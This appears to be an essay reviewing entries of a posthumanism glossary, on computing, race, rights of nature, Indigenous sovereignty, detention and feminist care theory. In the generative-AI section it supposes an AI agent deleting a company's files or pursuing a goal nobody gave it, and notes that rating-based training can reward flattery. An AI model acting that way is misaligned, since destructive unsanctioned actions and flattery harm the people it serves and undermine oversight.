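Klumbyte and Claude Draude's entry is about new materialist informatics, an approach to their own field that treats matter as active in computing. "Informatics" is the usual European name for computer science. In *Prospects for a New Materialist Informatics*, Klumbyte and Draude (2022) trace the idea to a 2003 interview in which Donna Haraway called for a materialist informatics. Their essay introduces a journal issue that grew out of a 2021 conference in Kassel.

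The entries argue that computer scientists should account for the minerals, hardware and bodies that computing depends on, and for how technology sorts people by race and sex. They also argue that designers should not assume they already know what a body can do, and that new materialists could learn from the practical methods of design, since theorists rarely have to build things that work.

Petra Gemeinboeck's study of robots, in the same issue, is a good example. Engineers often try to make robots move and respond like people because they assume similarity makes interaction easier. Gemeinboeck questions the idea of a normal human behind this aim and looks for ways people and robots can adjust to each other's movements while remaining different. A designer could test that assumption by comparing how well people work with a humanlike robot and a deliberately strange one.

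Matthew Fuller's entry, "Side Channel Attack", covers a more familiar case, in which a hacker recovers a secret key from physical traces of a computer's work, such as its power use or the time it takes. Even a mathematically secure program can leak its key through the machine running it. Security engineers discovered this without new materialism, but it shows why they can't treat software as purely abstract.

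Klumbyte and Draude admit that marking out the field was "a challenging, and perhaps impossible, task". Humanities scholars and engineers mean different things by "material", and the editors hope that this variety will be productive, but it also makes it hard to say what would count as a failure of the approach. They also admit that the issue and the conference lacked Indigenous and other non-Western perspectives, though the issue does include a conversation with the Indigenous game designer Outi Laiti and an article on Japanese data policy.

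### Race, empire and war

Paula Chakravartty and Mara Mills address that gap more directly in the title of their entry, "Postcolonial and Decolonial Computing". Postcolonial work on computing generally examines how technology designed in one place carries that place's assumptions to another. Decolonial work aims to undo the ways of knowing, owning and ruling that colonialism left behind. If a company adapts a farming app for Kenya by translating its menus, a postcolonial critic might ask whether the app is still designed for large American farms, and a decolonial critic might also ask why a foreign company should hold the data.

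Ezekiel Dixon-Román's entry, "Racializing Assemblages", uses the scholar Alexander Weheliye's term for the combinations of laws, institutions and practices that sort people into full humans, not-quite-humans and nonhumans. It points to a history that the lending example took for granted. Somebody had to define the two racial groups, and landlords, banks and governments may have helped to separate them into mostly different postcodes. A fairer lending model would not undo these divisions.

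The two military entries are Lauren Wilcox's "Swarm Warfare" and Sabiha Allouche's "Postcolonial Drone Scholarship". A swarm consists of many drones that coordinate with one another without an operator steering each one. Postcolonial scholars of drones study pilots and their governments, but pay particular attention to the people who live beneath the drones. The American "signature strikes" in Pakistan connect this subject to algorithmic governmentality. Officials approved attacks on men whose names they didn't know because the men's behaviour matched a pattern.

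### Situated Bayes

Klumbyte and Fuller have since returned to prediction with the mathematician Juni Schindler. Schindler, Klumbyte and Fuller (2025), in *Situated Bayes*, introduce a special issue of the journal *Computational Culture* on Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

Here θ is the unknown thing, y is the new evidence and p(θ) is the "prior", the belief held before seeing the evidence. The left-hand side is the revised belief.

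The invented lender can use this rule. It starts with a 50 per cent belief that an applicant from South has a steady job, then learns that the applicant has paid rent on time for a year. Suppose 90 per cent of people with steady jobs have such a record, and 30 per cent of everyone else. The revised belief is 0.45 / 0.60, or 75 per cent. If the rent record has no other bearing on repayment, the predicted default rate falls from 10 to 7 per cent and the applicant gets the loan. The same record would raise the lender's belief about an applicant from North from 90 to 96 per cent, so the neighbourhood's history still affects the result through the prior.

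Schindler and colleagues see a resemblance to "situated knowledge", the feminist idea that all knowledge comes from a particular position. A Bayesian has to start from a stated belief, which gives other people something to challenge. But "subjective" in statistics means only that a probability is somebody's degree of belief. It doesn't refer to the person's place in society. A banker and a tenant with the same prior, model and evidence must reach the same conclusion. The editors look for resonances and dissonances, and do not claim an exact match.

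Their most useful advice is to treat machine learning as a collection of techniques that people select and modify, rather than a single inevitable thing. They joke that this deprives critical theorists of their "sweeping scorn of mathematics". Another article in the issue, Apprich's *Learning How to Learn* (2025), presents Bayesian reasoning as a framework for forming hypotheses from prior knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with Rouvroy and Berns's account of software that finds patterns without any hypothesis. If a system uses prior knowledge, someone can be asked to defend that knowledge.

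### Generative models and agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before the glossary came out. Language models still rely on prediction, because developers first train them to predict the next piece of text. But users receive an answer or a program rather than a score attached to a person, so ideas about sorting people only partly apply to these models.

Proxy reasoning fits best. When an employer uses a language model to screen job applications, an applicant's school, hobbies and phrasing may all hint at race or class, and these proxies are harder to remove than a column of postcodes. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers as a proxy for quality, but people sometimes give high ratings to flattery.

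Algorithmic governmentality needs more revision. Rouvroy argued in 2014 that this form of power no longer works through language, but chatbots communicate in language, and users can ask them for reasons, even if those reasons don't accurately describe how they produced their answers. Some developers also publish the principles their models are meant to follow. These principles are explicit, unlike a profile, but no legislature debated them as it would a law. Rouvroy's contrast between profiles and laws doesn't account for rules that a company writes and imposes on everyone who uses its product.

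Käll's account of property applies to training data. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024) point out in *(Un)stable diffusions* that developers could not have trained large generative models without public data and public participation. A developer who trains a model on novels turns other people's writing into a commercial asset, much as Käll describes. But novelists' main complaint is usually about competition from the model, not affective control.

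Among other recent critics, Vogel and Quadflieg argue in *Designing from Some-Where* that generative models cut short the ambiguous, hands-on search for form by which designers learn. This seems likely if a designer accepts the first image offered, but less likely if the designer uses fifty images to start a debate with a client. Rouvroy treats distance from the world as a danger, but Skarpelis (2026), in *From Archives to Algorithms*, is less worried about it. Skarpelis compares research that uses computer-generated outputs with the work of historians, who have always reasoned from traces of people they can't meet. One important difference is that archival documents usually come from people who existed.

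AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or changing code with little supervision, are the hardest case. Swarm warfare is a partial precedent because many machines act together and it may be unclear who is responsible. The new materialist idea of agency is less helpful because it covers anything that makes a difference, including a pesticide. If an agent deletes a company's files, a new materialist can say that the agent, the server and a badly worded instruction all acted. The company also needs to know whether the agent misunderstood the instruction or was pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, because clearer wording might solve the first problem but would not solve the second.

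## The feminist, decolonial and Indigenous entries

For centuries Europeans treated enslaved and colonized people as less than fully human. Someone whose grandparents fought to be recognized as human may object when a philosopher proposes moving beyond the category. The glossary's entries on race, colonialism and Indigenous thought have to address this objection.

### Jackson's objection

Braidotti and Jones cite a warning about racism from Zakiyyah Iman Jackson, a scholar of Black literature and thought. As they summarize it, posthumanists risk racism when they ignore what Black and decolonial theorists have already written against humanism. This leads Braidotti and Jones to ask whose idea of humanity people are supposed to leave behind.

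Jackson (2020) argues in *Becoming Human* that Europeans mostly recognized Black people's humanity and put it to use, whereas most critics of racism say that Europeans denied it. Immanuel Kant, for example, placed Black and white people in a single species but still ranked one race above the other.

Jackson calls this treatment "ontologized plasticity", which is also the title of her entry. "Plasticity" means that slaveholders and scientists treated Black people as material they could shape into whatever they needed: less than human, more than human or both at once. "Ontologized" means that they presented this as a fact about what Black people are. For example, an enslaved woman in the American South might do the same field work as a man and also bear children whom her owner could sell. She was legally his property, but if she struck him, a court could try her as a responsible person.

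Some philosophers use "plasticity" more hopefully. *Plasticity and/as Race* (Happe, 2024) compares Jackson with Catherine Malabou, a French philosopher who sees radical potential in epigenetics, the study of how gene activity can change without changes to the genes themselves. If racism also works by treating bodies as changeable, showing that bodies can change does not by itself help anyone resist it.

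Australian history partly supports Jackson. Bignall's *Colonial Control* (2020) describes an international trade in the skulls and skeletons of Indigenous people, which European scientists measured to rank the races. By 1939 the University of Edinburgh held the remains of at least 600 Aboriginal people. Many of these scientists believed in a single human family, and colonizers used that belief to present conquest as a way of raising "primitive" people to a European standard. But other scientists thought the races were separate species, and their views helped to justify slavery. People were dominated whether or not they were recognized as human.

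Jackson goes further and argues that the pursuit of recognition leads to more domination. This claim is hard to reconcile with the abolition of slavery and with civil rights laws, which did protect people, though incompletely. Jackson does accept that Black people cannot simply opt out of humanism.

Braidotti and Jones agree with much of the objection, but reply that critical posthuman theory still addresses racism and empire because it joins its two critiques. They quote Braidotti's admission that people who were never considered fully human may struggle to feel positive about the posthuman, and answer that the theory challenges exactly this "exclusionary notion of the human".

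This is a good answer to the charge that posthumanists ignore race on principle, but it does not answer Jackson's deeper claim, because it still describes the problem as exclusion. Practice also falls short of principle. According to an essay for the online project Critical Posthumanism, interest in what anti-Black racism reveals about the idea of the human "remains an exception".

Jackson also gives the example of campaigners for great apes, who want stricter laws against capturing the animals. Most of the profit from the wildlife trade goes to the West, but the people prosecuted under such laws are likely to be poor Africans. Anyone who wants to give rights to nonhumans should therefore ask which people those rights could harm.

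### Rights of nature

Rights of nature laws give ecosystems rights or legal personality, so that people can bring claims on their behalf. Jones (2021), in *Posthuman International Law and the Rights of Nature*, noted that nobody had yet applied posthuman legal theory to law in practice and suggested starting with these laws.

*Rights of Nature* (Jones, 2022) describes two models. Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights of its own. New Zealand instead gave the Whanganui River legal personality, the status that lets a company own property or go to court. The Whanganui iwi, the river's Māori tribes, regard it as a living being and not as property, so they did not emphasize rights.

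| | Ecuador | Whanganui River |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Constitution of 2008 | Te Awa Tupua Act 2017 |
| What nature receives | Inherent rights, including the right to exist and regenerate | Access to the legal system, but no special right to protection |
| Area covered | The whole country | One river system |
| Who can act for it | Any person or community | An appointed guardian, Te Pou Tupua |
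| When interests conflict | Courts balance nature against development, and read doubtful laws in nature's favour | Existing private rights continue, and officials must consider the river |

Ecuadorian judges have sometimes enforced the rights of nature. One court held that killing any animal of an endangered species violates these rights, and another held that disrupting migration and breeding does too. In 2011 a provincial court ruled against a road project that had dumped rubble in the Vilcabamba River, on the grounds that public works must not prevent an ecosystem from regenerating.

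A 2015 case involved a company farming shrimp inside a coastal reserve. A lower court had sided with the company, but the Constitutional Court held that judges must take the rights of nature into account even in property disputes. The strongest ruling against development, which is not in Jones's entry, came in late 2021, when the court stopped mining in Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest.

Enforcement is much weaker than these cases suggest. Jones reports that industry and oil companies still cause rampant damage in Ecuador and that the authorities have yet to apply many of the provisions properly. The government also relies on oil revenue, so it has a financial reason not to enforce them.

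The New Zealand law requires less of property owners. For example, the Tongariro power scheme still diverts water from the river's headwaters under permits older than the Act. Jones writes that any actor, public or private, must "have particular regard to" the river's interests, but the Act places this duty only on people exercising powers under laws it lists. A farmer would mainly notice the river's new status when applying to the council for a permit.

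Jones concludes that the drafters fitted the law into the existing colonial legal order and avoided putting nature above companies' rights to exploit it. No one yet knows how a court would decide a direct conflict between the two. In Ecuador, anyone may sue on behalf of a forest, but there is a risk that no one will. Guardianship has a practical advantage here because it makes someone responsible for watching the river.

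Jones also has reservations about laws like New Zealand's because they protect an ecosystem only within its legal boundary, and pollution crosses boundaries easily. A factory just outside a forest with legal personality may still poison the rain that falls on it. Jones sees a problem of principle too, since posthuman theorists emphasize connections that cross any boundary.

Jones also considers whether these laws are human-centred, since they tie nature's health to that of local people. She answers that posthuman theory does not require putting nature in place of people. This answer works when the two have the same interests, but if a town beside a river wanted a dam for cheap electricity, somebody would still have to decide whether to speak for the town or the river.

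Indigenous peoples helped to create both laws, but not all Indigenous peoples support the approach. According to Jones, some Aboriginal nations in Australia have rejected it and want stronger Indigenous control of the environment instead. In the Philippines, a rights of nature bill did not involve Indigenous groups.

These laws have continued to spread. Jones (2024), in *Can the Rights of Nature Transform the Way Rights Are Conceptualized*, counts more than thirty countries with some version of them, though international law had gone no further than a nonbinding mention in a 2022 biodiversity agreement. New Zealand gave Mount Taranaki legal personality in January 2025. That November, Ecuadorians voted against calling an assembly to write a new constitution, so the 2008 constitution, with its rights of nature, was still in force at the start of 2026.

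### Acting as Country

In *Acting as Country*, Daryle Rigney explains an Aboriginal alternative. Rigney is a citizen of the Ngarrindjeri nation, whose lands lie around the mouth of the Murray River in South Australia. Bignall describes "Country" as a system in which people, animals, plants, land, water, sky, spirits and ancestors depend on one another, and warns that the concept translates poorly.

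Rigney argues that Aboriginal sovereignty consists mainly in carrying out a duty to protect Country. A Western state, by contrast, typically shows its sovereignty by controlling a territory and keeping others out. On Rigney's account, if Ngarrindjeri leaders oppose a drainage scheme that would dry out a wetland, they are exercising sovereignty, whether or not the government recognizes that sovereignty. Rights of nature would allow the wetland to be represented in the settlers' courts, but Rigney wants authority to rest with the people who already have obligations to it.

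This requires political institutions, and colonization destroyed or weakened many of them. Rigney therefore connects acting as Country to "nation re-building", in which a people identifies itself as a political community, organizes its own government and then acts through it.

The Ngarrindjeri have tried this. *Speaking as Country*, an account of their dealings with the South Australian authorities, describes how the Ngarrindjeri Regional Authority used contracts to make officials engage with it on its own cultural terms. According to Flinders University, the agreements recognized the Ngarrindjeri as sovereign partners in environmental management and allowed them to lead work on the river during a long drought, and this work contributed to a national river prize in 2015. Contracts are quicker to obtain than a new constitution, but they require a government willing to sign and honor them.

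Some Indigenous communities have supported mines on their land for the jobs and royalties, and Rigney's definition does not settle whether they are exercising sovereignty. They seem to be failing to if sovereignty means protecting Country, but they are exercising it if it means self-determination, though in a way many environmentalists would dislike. Rigney uses both ideas and says that Indigenous peoples everywhere share the goal of acting as Country. This universal claim is hard to reconcile with the editors' distrust of such claims.

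### Ex-colonialism and relational sovereignty

Simone Bignall's entries concern how Indigenous and settler governments might coexist. The word "postcolonial" fits India, which the British left, better than it fits Australia, where most of the settlers' descendants will stay. In *The Collaborative Struggle for Excolonialism*, Bignall defines ex-colonialism as an "exit from colonialism" that people achieve by collaborating across cultural differences. Bignall thinks political theorists pay too much attention to struggle and too little to collaboration.

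This exit could take the form of relational sovereignty. In *Colonial Humanism, Alter-Humanism and Ex-Colonialism*, Bignall (2022) envisages several sovereignties coexisting in a territory, whereas the usual Western view allows only one supreme authority. Jumbunna Research (2024), an Indigenous research centre in Sydney, made a similar case to a truth-telling commission in Victoria, arguing that the state could have no just future without negotiations based on "overlapping and shared sovereignty".

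An Indigenous nation and a state government might jointly manage a river, for example, with neither able to approve a dam alone. This would work well when they agreed, but if they disagreed the dam would not be built, which favours whoever opposes it. If the law let one side break the deadlock, that side would look much like an ordinary sovereign. Victoria's parliament passed Australia's first statewide treaty with First Peoples in October 2025, but a later parliament could repeal it by an ordinary vote.

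Bignall also presents Indigenous philosophies of how humans and nonhumans live together as allies of European posthumanism. They are thousands of years older, so it would be odd to treat them as a branch of it. Rigney similarly writes that Aboriginal ideas of sovereignty resonate with posthuman ones, not that they are the same.

### Theory from offshore detention

Since 2001, Australia has sent many asylum seekers who arrived by boat to camps on the Pacific island of Nauru and on Manus Island in Papua New Guinea. Behrouz Boochani, a Kurdish journalist from Iran, reached Manus in 2013. He wrote *No Friend But the Mountains* (2018) there in Persian and sent it out in text messages, which the philosopher Omid Tofighian translated into English. The two men developed Manus Prison Theory from this work and wrote the glossary's entry on it together.

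In the book, Boochani describes a "kyriarchal system", using a feminist theologian's word for forms of domination that reinforce one another. Guards controlled detainees through small rules as well as fences. Men queued for hours for food, and because those at the front ate better, they came to resent one another more than the people who ran the camp. Boochani and Tofighian also connect the prison to Australia's colonial history rather than treating it as a single bad policy. The theory has authority partly because a detainee developed it, when journalists had little access and researchers could usually write about detainees only from a distance.

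Elahe Zivardar and Mehran Ghadiri wrote the entry on the Nauru Imprisoned Exiles Collective. Zivardar, an Iranian artist and architect, was held on Nauru until 2019. Officials called the people they sent there "transferees", which makes their detention sound like an administrative matter. The collective uses "imprisoned exiles" in its name to counter that impression and describe what happened to them.

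The glossary lets students cite Boochani and Zivardar as thinkers, whereas scholars often quote refugees as witnesses and leave the theory to professors. A printed entry also preserves their terms after news coverage fades.

There are also risks. An academic book reaches few voters, and two pages on the theory of the prison may interest readers more than the demand to close it. In 2025, Australia signed a new agreement to send people to Nauru. The entry on Manus also lists the academic before Boochani, although Boochani was the one detained in the camp.

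A further tension with posthumanism is that a conventional human right helped to close the main camp on Manus. In 2016, Papua New Guinea's Supreme Court ruled that holding people on the island violated their constitutional right to liberty, and the camp closed the next year. Police then forced the remaining men into other accommodation, and many waited years for a permanent home. Jackson could cite their treatment as proof of how little recognition guarantees, but a detainee would still have had good reason to rely on the right.

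### Hydrofeminism

Astrida Neimanis's hydrofeminism starts from the fact that human bodies are mostly water, which enters from elsewhere and leaves again. Neimanis's *Bodies of Water* develops this into a feminist account of the body. A long-lasting chemical that a factory releases into a river can reach a town's drinking water, then a woman's blood and then her breast milk. The river, the mother and the baby are separate, but they share some of the same water and pollution.

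Many older feminist arguments treat the body as something a woman owns and should control. The French writers Luce Irigaray and Hélène Cixous, among others, object that male philosophers imagine self-sufficient individuals and forget that everyone came from a mother's body. Neimanis agrees, but treats the womb as only one example of how watery bodies support other lives, with a pond full of tadpoles as another. This broader view avoids defining women by their ability to bear children.

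Hydrofeminism is useful for thinking about pollution, but less useful for deciding who may do what to a body. Neimanis says that our bodies are never really autonomous. A campaigner for abortion rights needs the law to let a woman decide what happens to her body, however much water it shares with the world. The two views are compatible if "autonomous" means physically self-contained for Neimanis and free to decide for the campaigner, but a reader could easily confuse the two meanings.

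### Posthuman care

"Posthuman Care", by Braidotti and Klumbyte, takes up another long feminist debate, about care. In the 1970s, campaigners for wages for housework argued that employers depended on women's unpaid cooking, cleaning and child-rearing. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that moral theories had overvalued abstract rules and undervalued responsibility for particular people. Both focused mainly on care between humans.

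Care becomes posthuman, in the sense of Braidotti's wider work, when it is viewed through both parts of the posthuman convergence, the critique of humanism and the critique of anthropocentrism. The first draws attention to who does the caring, often poorly paid migrant women, and whose needs come first. The second adds animals, soil and rivers to those who need care, and machines and other nonhumans to those who help provide it. If a nursing home buys a robot to lift patients, a posthuman account would include the patient, the nurse it saves from back strain and the robot.

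The break with older feminism is smaller than the name suggests. In 1990, Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto had already defined care as everything people do to maintain and repair their world, including the environment. The idea that nonhumans also give care is newer. It is plausible if care means meeting a need, since a robot can lift a patient safely, but less so if care also means concern for the patient. Nursing home managers who overlook this difference may decide that they need fewer nurses.
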